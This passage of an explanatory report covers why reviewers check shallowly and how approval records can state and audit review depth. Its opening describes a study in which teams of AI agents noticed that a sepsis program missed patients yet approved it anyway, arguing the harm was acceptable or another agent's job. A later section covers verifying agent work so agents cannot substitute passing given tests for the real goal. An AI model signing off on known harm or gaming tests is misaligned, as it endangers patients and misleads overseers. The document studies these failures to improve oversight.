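The teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When an agent discovered this, the team was also less likely to try to fix it. Some agents argued that the problem was acceptable or that another agent should deal with it. The researchers call it "silent passthrough" when an agent notices the harm, does nothing about it and signs off. This is worse than a nominal approval, because the agent has evidence that it should reject the work.

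Averaged over the five models, the single agent's programs caught 24 percentage points more cases than the teams'. The difference fell to four points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it. This supports their explanation, *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. But the agents chose whether to test, so the adjustment can't prove that less testing caused the gap. The model that identified these behaviours in the transcripts also had access to each program's results, which could have influenced its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

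In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles. They had to balance readership against the amount of misinformation, and the safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table compares the ordinary team with several alternatives, in percentage points:

| Alternative to the ordinary team | Sepsis: gain in cases caught | News: gain in safety score |
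|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with safety lead and safety document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |

The *safety lead*, one of the eight programmers, was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file. The *safety document* set out the safety requirements, and the manager wrote it before dividing up the work. Having a safety lead made the teams test more. The safety document didn't increase testing, but the researchers infer that it made the programmers more cautious in their own parts.

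Telling every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap on the sepsis task. Having agents review each other's work did not close it either, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system.

The explanation is weaker for the news task, where testing, discovery and repair accounted for only about 16% of the single agent's advantage, and even that could be due to chance. The researchers chose both tasks because Shen and colleagues had already found a gap on them, so the typical gap may be smaller. In a further set of ten consulting tasks, the gap was clear for one older model and smaller or absent for most of the others. All the models were Claude models.

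Peer review failed where the critic in Zhang and colleagues' study succeeded, but the jobs were different. The critic examined a finished product that was either right or wrong. The team's reviewers approved one part at a time, while the main danger was in how the assembled program treated patients. Their tasks also had no single correct answer, so a reviewer could find nothing broken in a program that missed many cases and approve it.

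## Why checking becomes shallower under load and routine

Many of the people in these cases knew how to check properly but didn't. One of the Bedford pilots used to do a full control check before every flight, and the nurses in Westbrook's hospital could presumably have calculated each dose themselves. Lack of time, habit, boredom and trust in a colleague could explain why they didn't, and these causes usually occur together in real workplaces. Psychologists have studied most of them separately, in experiments where they know which answers are wrong.

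### Too little time for each item

A reviewer who gets more items in the same working day has to spend less time on each. To see how much this could matter, suppose that a reviewer who spends *t* minutes on a faulty item finds the fault with this probability:

detection rate = 1 − exp(−*t*/5)

In this formula, each extra minute gives the reviewer about an 18% chance of finding a fault she hasn't found yet. The curve is an illustrative assumption and is not based on measurements of real reviewers.

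The reviewer has 480 minutes, and 2% of the items are faulty:

| Items | Minutes per item | Detection rate | Faulty items | Faults caught | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8 | 80% | 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| 120 | 4 | 55% | 2.4 | 1.32 | 1.08 |
| 240 | 2 | 33% | 4.8 | 1.58 | 3.22 |
| 480 | 1 | 18% | 9.6 | 1.74 | 7.86 |

The log would show every item as reviewed in all four cases. With eight times as many items, the reviewer misses about 32 times as many faults, because there are more faults and she finds a smaller share of them.

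The number of faults she catches also rises, from 0.96 to 1.74. A manager who counts only the faults reviewers report could conclude that the busiest reviewer is doing the best job.

With 480 items, she could instead study 60 for eight minutes each and approve the other 420 unread. She would catch only 0.96 faults that way, so under this curve a quick look at everything is better. But if she needs a minute just to open an item and understand what it is for, she will catch nothing by spending one minute on each of the 480, whereas studying 60 for eight minutes each will still catch about 0.9 faults. The better choice depends on the shape of the curve, which an organisation would have to measure for its own work.

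The assumed curve suits some faults better than others. According to *Errors in visual search*, people may miss clearly visible targets almost completely at random, so someone who overlooks one could well find it by looking longer. When targets were harder to see, people were more likely to miss the same ones again. More time would not have helped Citibank's staff, because they didn't know that the FRONT and FUND fields mattered. For faults like that, the curve should level off well below 100%.

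### Repeated warnings and prompts

Habituation can begin after a few repetitions. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, cites a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to two seconds within three exposures. People need less time to recognise a message they have already read, so the drop doesn't prove that they had stopped considering it.

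In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of 22 people as they looked at 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary software screens, six times each. Activity fell steadily with each repetition in 13 brain regions and rose in two others, which belong to a network linked to inattention.

The decline was similar for warnings and ordinary screens, so a warning's content seems to do little to prevent habituation. But the participants only had to say whether each image was common in their experience, so the scans can't show whether they would have ignored a real threat.

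Some of the same researchers ran a three-week field experiment closer to ordinary life. Participants downloaded Android apps and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. For one group the warnings always looked the same, and for another they varied. By the end, 55% of the first group were still behaving safely, compared with nearly 80% of the second, according to *Tuning out security warnings*, an article from the Fox School of Business, where one of the researchers worked.

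This result helps distinguish habituation from a considered decision to ignore warnings. If people had stopped responding only because they had learned that the warnings were usually harmless, changing the design should have made no difference. But the warnings' appearance can't fully explain the decline in safe behaviour, because it occurred in both groups. In a related five-day experiment, attention to warnings partly recovered between workdays, so time away from the prompts may also help.

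### Rare faults

People are more likely to miss something if it seldom appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with images somewhat like X-rays of luggage. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), ran a similar experiment in which 20 volunteers looked for a tool among other objects. Half of the volunteers could press a key to correct their previous answer. The table shows the share of targets that people missed:

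| Images containing a target | Wolfe and colleagues | Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 16% | 19% | 10% |
| 1% or 2% | 30% | 31% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people often noticed the rare target but had already pressed the key for "absent", because that was nearly always the right answer. An undo button on an approval screen could let approvers correct slips like this, but it wouldn't help those who never saw the fault. The study had only ten people in each group, and Wolfe and colleagues later found that allowing corrections did not remove the higher miss rate for rare targets in harder searches.

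Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether rarity also affects experts at work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cancers in the workload from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

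The 15 cancers that the radiologists missed in the clinic were possible to see. In the later session, all six readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

The two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was. In the session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and their answers would not affect a patient, which might have made them readier to report a cancer. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, because people should try harder with patients they believe are real. They add that a perfect comparison is impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their ordinary patients had cancer.

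People might miss rare targets because they see them less well or because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity did not consistently affect how well people could tell targets from other items, but it made them much more reluctant to say a target was present. By analogy, an approver who has seen hundreds of sound payments may notice an odd figure as readily as before but be quicker to assume it has an innocent explanation.

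The size of this shift is uncertain. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which may reflect publication bias, and the researchers could not get usable data for more than half of the eligible comparisons.

The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after each answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Many approvers never learn whether they were right, so the effect on their work may be smaller than in these experiments. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and counted more borderline cases as targets when clear ones became rare.

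Most attempts to help people find rare targets have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people answer more slowly. Only short bursts of searches with many targets and feedback increased the detection of rare targets, and they also increased false alarms. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that people who have to slow down may wait before they start to search, so a minimum review time might have little effect on approvals.

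### Wandering attention

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed more jumps after the first half hour because their *vigilance*, the ability to stay alert for occasional signals, had declined. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in such experiments are fleeting, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Approvers can usually look again too, so a brief lapse should matter less.

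A recent experiment suggests that mind wandering may explain much of why people miss rare targets more often. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed results from 60 people who each searched for a letter T among Ls about 1,400 times. The T appeared in 10% of the searches for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses, the target's rarity added little to predictions of accuracy once the researchers had accounted for mind wandering.

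That conclusion depends on accurate self-reports. The researchers gave no feedback so that people would not blame their mistakes on mind wandering. But Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers often noticed their own misses without feedback, so some participants may have realised they had just missed a T and inferred that they hadn't been concentrating.

There is a hint of this in the results. People in the group with rare targets reported more mind wandering after searches that contained a target, but not clearly more after searches that didn't. They couldn't have known which kind was coming, so their attention at the start should have been the same for both.

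### Relying on a machine or a colleague

Automation bias is hard to detect in ordinary work because the machine is usually right. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested it with a simulated flight task in which some participants had an automated monitor and others had only the instruments. When the monitor failed to report a problem, participants who had it were more likely to miss the problem than those without it. Some also followed the monitor's wrong advice even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

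The EDPS lists the belief that automation does not influence human judgement among the flawed assumptions behind human oversight. An employee who sees the computer's recommendation before the evidence has been primed by it, much like the second nurse in Westbrook's hospital study.

Adding a second checker may not help much. In a follow-up experiment published in 2000, Skitka's team found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss the unannounced problems and follow the wrong advice. Wolfe's volunteers also did no better at finding rare targets when they searched in pairs.

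These results don't show why the second person added so little. Both people may have missed the same things, like the three approvers at Citibank, or each may have tried less hard because the other was there. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) separated reduced effort from other explanations by asking people to shout as loudly as they could. People shouted less loudly when they believed others were shouting with them, even when they were shouting alone.

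An experiment similar to the one on shouting would work for payment checks, although the two tasks have little in common. Researchers could tell some reviewers that a colleague will check the same items and tell others that nobody else will, then compare how many known faults each group catches.

### Pay and targets

Incentives can improve people's checking. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards weakened the tendency to miss rare targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports a similar benefit when the task itself motivated people.

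Neither experiment offered a reward for getting through more items, which is a common incentive at work. Such a reward would probably make checks shallower, because the easiest way to earn it is to spend less time on each item. The evidence for this comes mainly from cases such as Robodebt.

### When a light check is rational

People sometimes have good reasons to check lightly. Fox School of Business (2017) notes, in an article on warnings research, that devoting our brains' full resources to everything would be pointless. Evans and colleagues also think that reluctance to report rare things is usually sensible, since a light in the night sky, for example, is probably not a flying saucer.

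A check is worth its cost only if:

*b* × *L* × *d* > *c*

As before, *b* is the base rate and *d* the detection rate. *L* is the loss from approving a faulty item, and *c* is the cost of checking one item. If 2% of payments are faulty, a missed fault costs $1,000 and a check catches 80% of faults, then the check saves $16 per payment on average. It is worth doing if it costs less than that. (This leaves out the cost of wrongly rejecting sound payments.)

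If detection follows the curve assumed earlier and a reviewer's time costs $1 a minute, she should stop checking when another minute would prevent less than $1 of loss. This happens after 5 × ln(*b* × *L*/5) minutes, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the result is zero or negative, she shouldn't check at all.

| Base rate | Loss from a missed fault | Best review time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1,000 | 6.9 minutes |
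| 0.5% | $1,000 | None |
| 0.5% | $100,000 | 23 minutes |

In the second case, the organisation should drop the approval because even a quick check costs more than it saves. The third case shows that a long check can still be worthwhile for a rare fault if the fault is expensive enough.

The base rate also affects how suspicious a reviewer should be. Suppose that rejecting a sound item is as bad as approving a faulty one. If half of the items are faulty, she should reject an item whenever the evidence is more likely for a faulty item than for a sound one. If only 1% are faulty, she should reject it only when the evidence is at least 99 times as likely for a faulty item as for a sound one. But if 1% are faulty and approving a faulty item is 99 times as bad as rejecting a sound one, she should be as suspicious as in the first case.

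### Whether reviewers can make this calculation

Light checking is rational only if the reviewer knows the base rate. The overloaded reviewer in the first table finds 1.74 faults in 480 items. Her shallow checks miss most of the faults, so if she assumes she found them all, she will conclude that only 0.36% of items are faulty, when the true figure is 2%. With a loss of $1,000, her estimate makes checking seem not worthwhile, although the true rate justifies nearly seven minutes per item.

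Telling her the true rate might not be enough. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations people form from experience affect their searches differently than expectations they get from instructions.

She might also know how common faults are overall but not how common each kind is. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches by people playing Airport Scanner, a phone game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The players had little to lose, whereas at work the rarest kind of fault may be the most expensive. They also had less practice at recognising the rarest items than the common ones.

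The base rate must also stay stable. Last year's figure may no longer apply if a supplier changes its software or a team starts using AI agents. Light checking can itself raise the rate, because people who know that nobody reads their expense claims have less reason to fill them in carefully.

Finally, the reviewer has to bear the loss from a missed fault, or act as if she did. Suppose a missed fault costs her employer $1,000 but costs her only $50, perhaps through a smaller bonus. If 2% of items are faulty, the best review time is 6.9 minutes for her employer and zero for her. Often the loss falls on someone outside the organisation, such as the borrower in a foreclosure or the patient whose insurance claim is denied, and then the employer may also have too little reason to check.

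The Bedford pilots skipped the check even though they bore the loss themselves. Suppose the check costs $10 in time and fuel and an accident costs $70 million. The check is then worthwhile if, without it, crews would take off with the lock on more than once in seven million flights. These figures are invented, but with any realistic figures, 175 uneventful take-offs would be too few to show that the risk was low enough to ignore.

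### Which causes the cases support

Each cause predicts that a different change would make checks deeper, so experiments can distinguish causes that look the same in an approval record:

| Possible cause | Change that should help | Cases that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Fewer items per reviewer | GMAC's affidavits |
| Habituation | Fewer prompts, or prompts that vary | Citigroup's pop-ups in London, Claude Code's permission prompts |
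| Rare faults | More faults among the items | Mammograms, the Bedford control checks |
| Declining vigilance | Rest breaks | Possibly the Claude Code testers |
| Automation bias | Seeing the evidence before the machine's answer | Robodebt |
| Someone else also checks | Sole responsibility for the check | Primed checks by nurses, teams of AI agents |
| Rewards for speed | Rewards for finding faults | Robodebt, Debby Day's account of Cigna |

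The evidence that lack of time made checking shallow is strongest at GMAC, where one man could not have read all the documents he signed. It is weaker for the Utah judges, who had fairly little to read in total. Busy shifts, an expectation that nearly every application is sound, and trust in the police could each explain their short reviews, and the timestamps can't distinguish between them.

At Bedford, a long routine without a fault fits better as an explanation, as in the NTSB's account of procedural drift, than a shortage of time or a reward for speed, neither of which seems likely.

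The primed checks in the hospital Westbrook studied suggest that nurses relied on a colleague. But an independent calculation takes longer, so the nurses may have checked this way because of time pressure.

The GitHub review records can't show whether reviewers had become habituated or trusted better code with good reason. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, lack of time alone could explain the lighter reviews.

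In both the Revlon payment and the skipped steps at Air Midwest, the staff were mistaken about what the job required, so a lighter workload would probably not have helped. None of the seven causes explains either case well.

The Claude Code testers' results are the hardest to explain. Their lower detection rate late in a session could reflect habituation or declining vigilance, but dangerous commands were also rare, which may have lowered the rate throughout. An experiment could separate these causes by randomly assigning testers to get breaks, prompts that change in appearance, or dangerous commands more often. If only the breaks improved detection, that would suggest declining vigilance, whereas improvement from only the changing prompts would suggest habituation.

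## How an approval can state the depth of its check

A reviewer who has one minute per item can't check each one thoroughly, but she can record that her check was quick. The people who rely on her approval can then decide whether a quick check is enough. A *declared depth* is a statement in the approval record of what the approver checked, how, and how thoroughly. Security assessors, auditors and programmers already use several versions of this statement, some of which commit the signer to much more than others.

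### Separate levels for depth and coverage

SP 800-53A, NIST's (2022) revised guide to assessing security controls, treats depth and coverage as separate choices. It also distinguishes three methods, which Ross and Pillitteri (2024) describe in *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*. An assessor can examine documents and equipment, interview people, or test whether something behaves as expected.

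Suppose a company must close the accounts of employees who leave. An assessor could read the policy, talk to the administrators and try to log in to former employees' accounts. Each method gets separate levels for depth and coverage, so the assessor might skim the policy but test many accounts.

NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, written for an earlier edition of the guide, gives each level of reading its own verb:

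| Level | Depth when reading a document | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | *Review*: look for the required content and obvious errors | A representative sample |
| Focused | *Study*: look for the same things in more depth | The basic sample plus specific items that matter to the assessment |
| Comprehensive | *Analyze*: work out in detail whether the document is correct, complete and consistent | A "sufficiently large" sample |

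An assessor who records a basic review claims only that the document has the required content and no obvious errors. Comprehensive coverage calls for a "sufficiently large" sample without giving a number, so one assessor could record it after testing 50 accounts and another after testing 500. It would help to record the count as well.

The final finding also may not show what happened. Under Ross and Pillitteri's procedures, a requirement is either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", and the second can mean that the assessor couldn't get enough information. A company that left old accounts open and a company that refused to show its accounts could both get "other than satisfied".

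### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors indicate how deeply they checked through the wording of their conclusions. The *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)*, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), applies to information other than past financial accounts, such as a company's carbon emissions. It has two levels of assurance.

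For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. The conclusion is worded positively, as an opinion that the emissions figures are properly stated. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk. The conclusion is worded negatively, as a statement that nothing has come to the auditor's attention to suggest that the figures are materially wrong.

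Paul, who read none of his 1,000 payment requests, could truthfully say that nothing had come to his attention. A negative conclusion is therefore worth little unless the reader knows what the auditor did. For this reason, the standard requires the report to summarize the work. A limited assurance report must also explain that the work was less extensive and the assurance substantially lower.

One report can contain both levels. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) include a model report for a listed company that combines reasonable and limited assurance. An auditor could, for example, give reasonable assurance on the fuel the company burned and limited assurance on emissions estimated by its suppliers. A single level for the whole report would overstate the depth of one check or understate the depth of the other.

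### Review tags in the Linux kernel

Thousands of programmers develop the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, and they work together mostly by email. They record their approval of a *patch*, a proposed change, by adding tags containing their names.

One of these tags, Reviewed-by, came into use before people had agreed on what it meant. Corbet (2007) therefore proposed a "reviewer's statement of oversight", which is still in the Linux kernel document *Submitting patches*. Reviewers who add the tag state that they carried out a technical review, raised any problems with the submitter and were satisfied with the response. They also state that they believe the patch is worthwhile and know of no issue that should keep it out of the kernel.

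| Tag | What the signer claims | What the tag leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Acked-by | They accept the patch, or the part that affects their own code | Whether they did a technical review |
| Tested-by | They tested the patch successfully in some environment | Which tests and which environment |
| Reviewed-by | They made the statement of oversight | How much of the patch they read, and how closely |

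In the 2007 discussion, the developer Jeremy Fitzhardinge valued Tested-by above Acked-by because it was empirical. He wrote that someone who adds Acked-by may not have read beyond the summary. The official description of Acked-by was less clear for years, and newcomers misunderstood the tag, so Ojeda later wrote a clarification. According to his text, a maintainer may use Acked-by after a less thorough review, and an important user may add it without any technical review.

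According to the documentation, a patch's author should also remove the Reviewed-by and Tested-by tags if the patch changes substantially, because the people named have not checked the new version.

In May 2026, developers argued about whether a machine could make the reviewer's statement. An AI review tool called Sashiko had begun adding Reviewed-by tags to patches in which it found no problems. In *Stop false review statements*, Kozlowski (2026) objected that a tool cannot make such a statement and said that 80–90% of Sashiko's findings were false alarms. Another developer, Guenter Roeck, estimated that 80–90% were correct. He said the tool had found real bugs in patches that already had Reviewed-by tags, presumably from people.

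Konstantin Ryabitsev added that the tag makes the reviewer responsible for the change, and that other developers will write to the reviewer if it causes trouble. Sashiko's developer stopped adding the tags and agreed to report clean results in ordinary text. Kozlowski then proposed limiting Reviewed-by to "a person with known identity", and Corbet accepted the proposal on 25 May.

The argument was hard to settle because Reviewed-by records both who will answer for the patch and how well someone checked it. Sashiko might check a patch closely even though it can't answer for it, and a person can take responsibility for a patch after barely looking at it. Separate entries for the two would avoid this confusion.

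Corbet suggested a new tag, "Scanned-by", for automated reviews. Theodore Ts'o pointed out that such a tag would not show what the scan found, even if it included the model's name. In a later debate about patches written with AI, Jori Koolstra argued that the important information is what the developer used the AI for. Ryabitsev tried out tags that list these uses, such as "design, codegen, tests".

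### Thoroughness and understanding in cargo-crev

Programmers who use the language Rust build much of their software from packages written by strangers. With cargo-crev, they can publish signed reviews of these packages and use reviews by people they trust. Each review has a rating, from negative to strong, and separate levels for thoroughness and understanding. MaulingMonkey (2019), in *crev-proofs*, reproduces the official definitions of thoroughness, with a rough time for each:

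| Thoroughness | Kind of review | Time per file |
|---|---|---|
| High | Long, deep and focused | An hour or more |
| Medium | Standard, focused code review | About 15 minutes |
| Low | Low intensity | About 2 minutes |
| None | Skimming, an incomplete review or no review | Seconds |

The times make exaggerated claims easier to recognise. A reviewer who claims high thoroughness for a package of 40 files is claiming to have done at least 40 hours of work.

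A reviewer's understanding can range from none to complete. It needs its own level because someone can spend an hour on a file of cryptography and still not follow it. But reviewers can misjudge how much they understand. Citibank's three approvers, for example, would probably have said they understood the Revlon payment well.

The times mean little for an AI model, which can read a file in seconds. According to dpc.pw's *llm reviews in cargo crev*, reviews have had fields for the use of AI since version 0.27. The source code of crev, the system behind the tool, includes fields for the model's name, its version if available, and whether a person guided it during the review.

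The tool can also start an AI agent ten times in a row to review one package each time. The agent then prepares a script that a person can use to look over and sign all the reviews. This makes it easy to sign ten reviews without reading them. The field for human guidance wouldn't reveal that, because it records whether someone guided the agent, not whether the signer checked its findings. People who distrust AI reviews can ignore them.

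### When a review of a small update counts for the whole package

A bug report to cargo-crev describes how two honest reviews can together give a false impression. One trusted reviewer reads all of version 1.0 with medium thoroughness and understanding. Another reads only the differences between 1.0 and 1.0.1, which are tiny changes such as corrected typos in the documentation. She understands them completely and records "high" for both thoroughness and understanding. If a user asks the tool to accept only packages reviewed with high understanding, version 1.0.1 passes.

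To see how misleading this is, suppose that the package has 10,000 lines and the update changed 20:

| Part of version 1.0.1 | Lines | Level of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged since version 1.0 | 9,980 | Medium |
| Changed in the update | 20 | High |

The "high" label is true of 0.2% of the package. The tool's mistake was to apply a level for depth without checking its coverage.

The maintainer agreed that this was a problem. He had planned to make the tool trace each update back to the last full review and use the lowest level it found on the way, but had not yet done so. With that change, the package in this example would correctly count as medium.

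Using the lowest level can mislead in the opposite direction. If the full review was rated high but someone only glanced at the 20 new lines, the whole package would be rated low. A cautious user might want that, since 20 lines can hide malicious code, but she would be better off knowing which 20 lines nobody had read closely, so she could read them herself.

For that, each review would have to record its scope: the exact version and the parts that the reviewer read. Software could then find the deepest review of each part as it now stands, and use the weakest part for the whole:

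depth of the package = lowest, over all its parts, of (highest level among the reviews of that part)

This gives the original example a rating of medium, and the record would show which parts are weak. But the rating still treats the parts as separate. Changing one number in a settings file can make 500 unchanged lines behave differently, so someone who reviews an update should also record whether she looked at the code that depends on the changed parts.

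### Keeping "not verified" in the result

Automated checkers face a similar problem when they combine many small checks into one verdict. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, propose that a checker should save the evidence for each check and report a failed or unavailable check as "not verified". Their system checks the work of AI agents in five steps:

1. A language model divides the agent's work into separate claims.
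2. A model lists what the task requires. It doesn't see the agent's work, so the agent can't replace the real goal with an easier one, such as passing the tests it was given.
3. A critic looks for results that would meet the listed requirements but fail the task, or the reverse.
4. For each requirement, one model proposes a check, another runs it and a third reviews the evidence.
5. An ordinary program calculates the verdict by fixed rules, so no language model can award a pass directly.

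The verdict depends on the weakest result:

| Result of the checks | Verdict |
|---|---|
| All requirements hold, with conclusive evidence | Verified |
| All hold, but some of the evidence is limited | Supported |
| All the completed checks passed, but at least one requirement could not be checked | Partial |
| A check broke down, or all the evidence comes from the agent's own log | Unverified |
| Conclusive evidence shows that a mandatory requirement is not met | Refuted |

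Under these rules, the shop that skipped 12 payment tests because a server was down could have received "partial" at best, instead of "Success".

Sun and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench, using five recorded attempts at each task. On 36 tasks, some attempts had passed and others had failed, and the system ranked a correct attempt first on 30 of these. A judge that used the same model but only scored the agent's transcript did so on 24, and the best published version of that judge did so on about 28. A tie counted as a success if any of the attempts tied for first was correct, which may favour a system with only a few possible verdicts.

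The saved evidence was useful when the benchmark was wrong. One task asked for a fast program to calculate a property of a matrix (a grid of numbers) and gave an equation that every answer had to satisfy. The benchmark tested the program on only one matrix of each size and gave it full marks. Sun and colleagues' system tried the program on 4,083 matrices and found one for which the answer did not satisfy the equation. It saved that matrix, so anyone can rerun the program and confirm the failure.

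The system can also issue a wrong certificate. In one task, an agent had to find the document that ranked fifth for similarity to a query. The system compared the agent's answer with the agent's own incorrect ranking, in effect a primed check, and returned "verified". When the researchers substituted a stronger model, the verdict changed to "partial", but that model repeated some of the first model's other mistakes. Agents that used the system while they worked also took about ten times as long.

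### A sample record for one code change

People can use the same ideas in a short form. Imagine that an AI agent has changed a shop's software so that staff can refund part of an order, and that a programmer called Nadia reviews the change. Her record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approved by Nadia, 3 March, 14:10, version 7f3a |
| Scope | Read 180 changed lines of code closely. Skimmed 60 lines of translated text. Read the two older functions that call the new code. |
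| Method | Traced each way of issuing a refund, to confirm that refunds can't exceed the payment. Ran the 24 existing tests and wrote two more, for a repeated refund and an excessive one. |
| Evidence | Test log 5512: 25 passed, 1 skipped |
| Omissions | Not verified: refunds in foreign currencies. The test needs the exchange-rate service, which was down. |
| Independence | Did not write the change or instruct the agent. Read the code before reading the agent's summary. |
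| Time | 35 minutes |

A bare "approved" would contain only the first row. It would be just as valid, but the shop's manager would have no reason to hold back foreign refunds until someone had tested them. If a customer later received two refunds for one order, an investigator could check the log to see whether Nadia's test covered that case. With only the first row, the investigator would have to ask Nadia, who might not remember.

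The omissions field is probably the most useful and the least natural to fill in, because people tend to describe what they did. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* now requires an AI assistant that finds and fixes a bug to say explicitly if it could not build the fix, test it or reproduce the bug. At Air Midwest, this field would have had to list the nine skipped steps. But approvers can only list omissions they know about, so the field would not have helped at Citibank.

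The independence field should also identify any AI model that took part. The rustc-dev-guide, a handbook for people who work on Rust itself, advises against relying on the model that wrote a change as its only reviewer, because models are sometimes biased toward their own output.

### Objections to declaring depth

People may exaggerate how much they checked. Nurses in Copenhagen ticked items that their teams had skipped, and Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC swore to detailed affidavits after checking little more than the main figures. A longer form can therefore lead to more false statements rather than more checking.

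Approval forms work best when they ask for results instead of ticks or grades. A nurse can tick "dose checked" without checking anything, but if the form asks for the dose she calculated, she has to calculate it or copy it. Specific claims are also easier to disprove, and the next section covers ways to test them.

Reputation also helps, at least among people who know each other's work. In a 2019 discussion about keeping reviews meaningful, Ts'o said he ignored a bare Acked-by from anyone whose judgement he had no reason to trust. Reputation helps less in a large company where the person relying on an approval has never met the approver.

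Default values are a less obvious danger. In crev's code, a new positive review defaults to low thoroughness and medium understanding. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each file and leaves these settings unchanged has claimed, perhaps without noticing, to have spent about two minutes per file and to have a good understanding of the code.

Fields that affect trust should therefore start empty or at "not verified", so that approvers don't claim a check by leaving them unchanged. The field for human guidance in crev already works this way, since leaving it out is taken to mean that nobody guided the AI. Empty fields will annoy careful approvers who hate forms, but overstating a check is usually the worse mistake.

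The extra paperwork could even make checks shallower. If a reviewer had two minutes for each item and a form took one of them, she would find 18% of the faults instead of 33%, based on the curve assumed in the previous section.

Software can fill in much of the record, including the version, the test log and the files the reviewer opened. For minor changes, one line such as "tests passed, code not read" is enough. A full record makes more sense where a missed fault would do enough damage to justify a long review. The organisation also has to set a minimum depth for each kind of change, or people may declare a light check every time.

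Lawyers may raise the hardest objection. If Nadia writes that she did not verify foreign refunds and the shop then loses money on them, her record shows that someone knew they had not been verified. A company might prefer a plain "approved", which would leave no such evidence.

A plain "approved" can cause legal trouble. Uber lost a court case in Amsterdam partly because it could not show what its reviewers had done, and GMAC caused a scandal by filing affidavits that claimed more than the signer knew. Auditors have offered limited assurance for years, and they tell clients how much less work it involves than an audit. Linux kernel reviewers state that they have done a technical review but do not guarantee that the patch will work.

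Whether an honest record reduces the legal risk will depend on the country, the contract and whether the approver had a duty to check more. A hospital can't escape its duty to check a dose by recording that nobody did. In such cases, the record is useful mainly before harm occurs, while someone can still do the missing check. Managers would have to treat "not verified" as a request for that check, because staff who expect punishment will leave the field blank.

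## How the depth of checking can be audited

Nadia's record of the refund change is more useful than a bare "approved", but she could have invented parts of it. To find out whether approvers check as closely as they claim, an organisation has to compare some of their records with evidence they didn't write themselves. It can do this in five main ways:

| Method | What it measures | Main cost | How people can game it |
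|---|---|---|---|
| Activity records, such as review time | Whether there was enough activity for a real check | Very little, because software already keeps the logs | Leave the file open, or write trivial comments |
| Independent recordings | What people did and said | Equipment, analysis and a loss of privacy | Go through the motions for the camera |
| Repeating a sample of checks | Faults that the first checker approved | At least as much per item as the first check | Show the second checker the first result, or steer the sample towards easy items |
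| Seeded faults | The detection rate for the kinds of fault seeded | Making realistic faults and removing them afterwards | Learn to recognise the seeds, or warn colleagues |
| Tracing failures back to the approval | Which approvals let through faults that later came to light | An investigation, on top of the harm itself | Avoid looking for failures, or blame something else |

### Why review times and comments make bad targets

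The timestamps on Utah's search warrants were informative partly because nobody seems to have used them to evaluate the judges. Suppose instead that a software company notices that its careful reviewers spend 20 minutes on each change and write four comments, while its careless ones spend two minutes and write none. It then requires everyone to spend at least ten minutes and write two comments. A careless reviewer can comply by leaving the change open for ten minutes without reading it and asking the author to rename two variables. The logs would then look better even though the detection rate had not changed.

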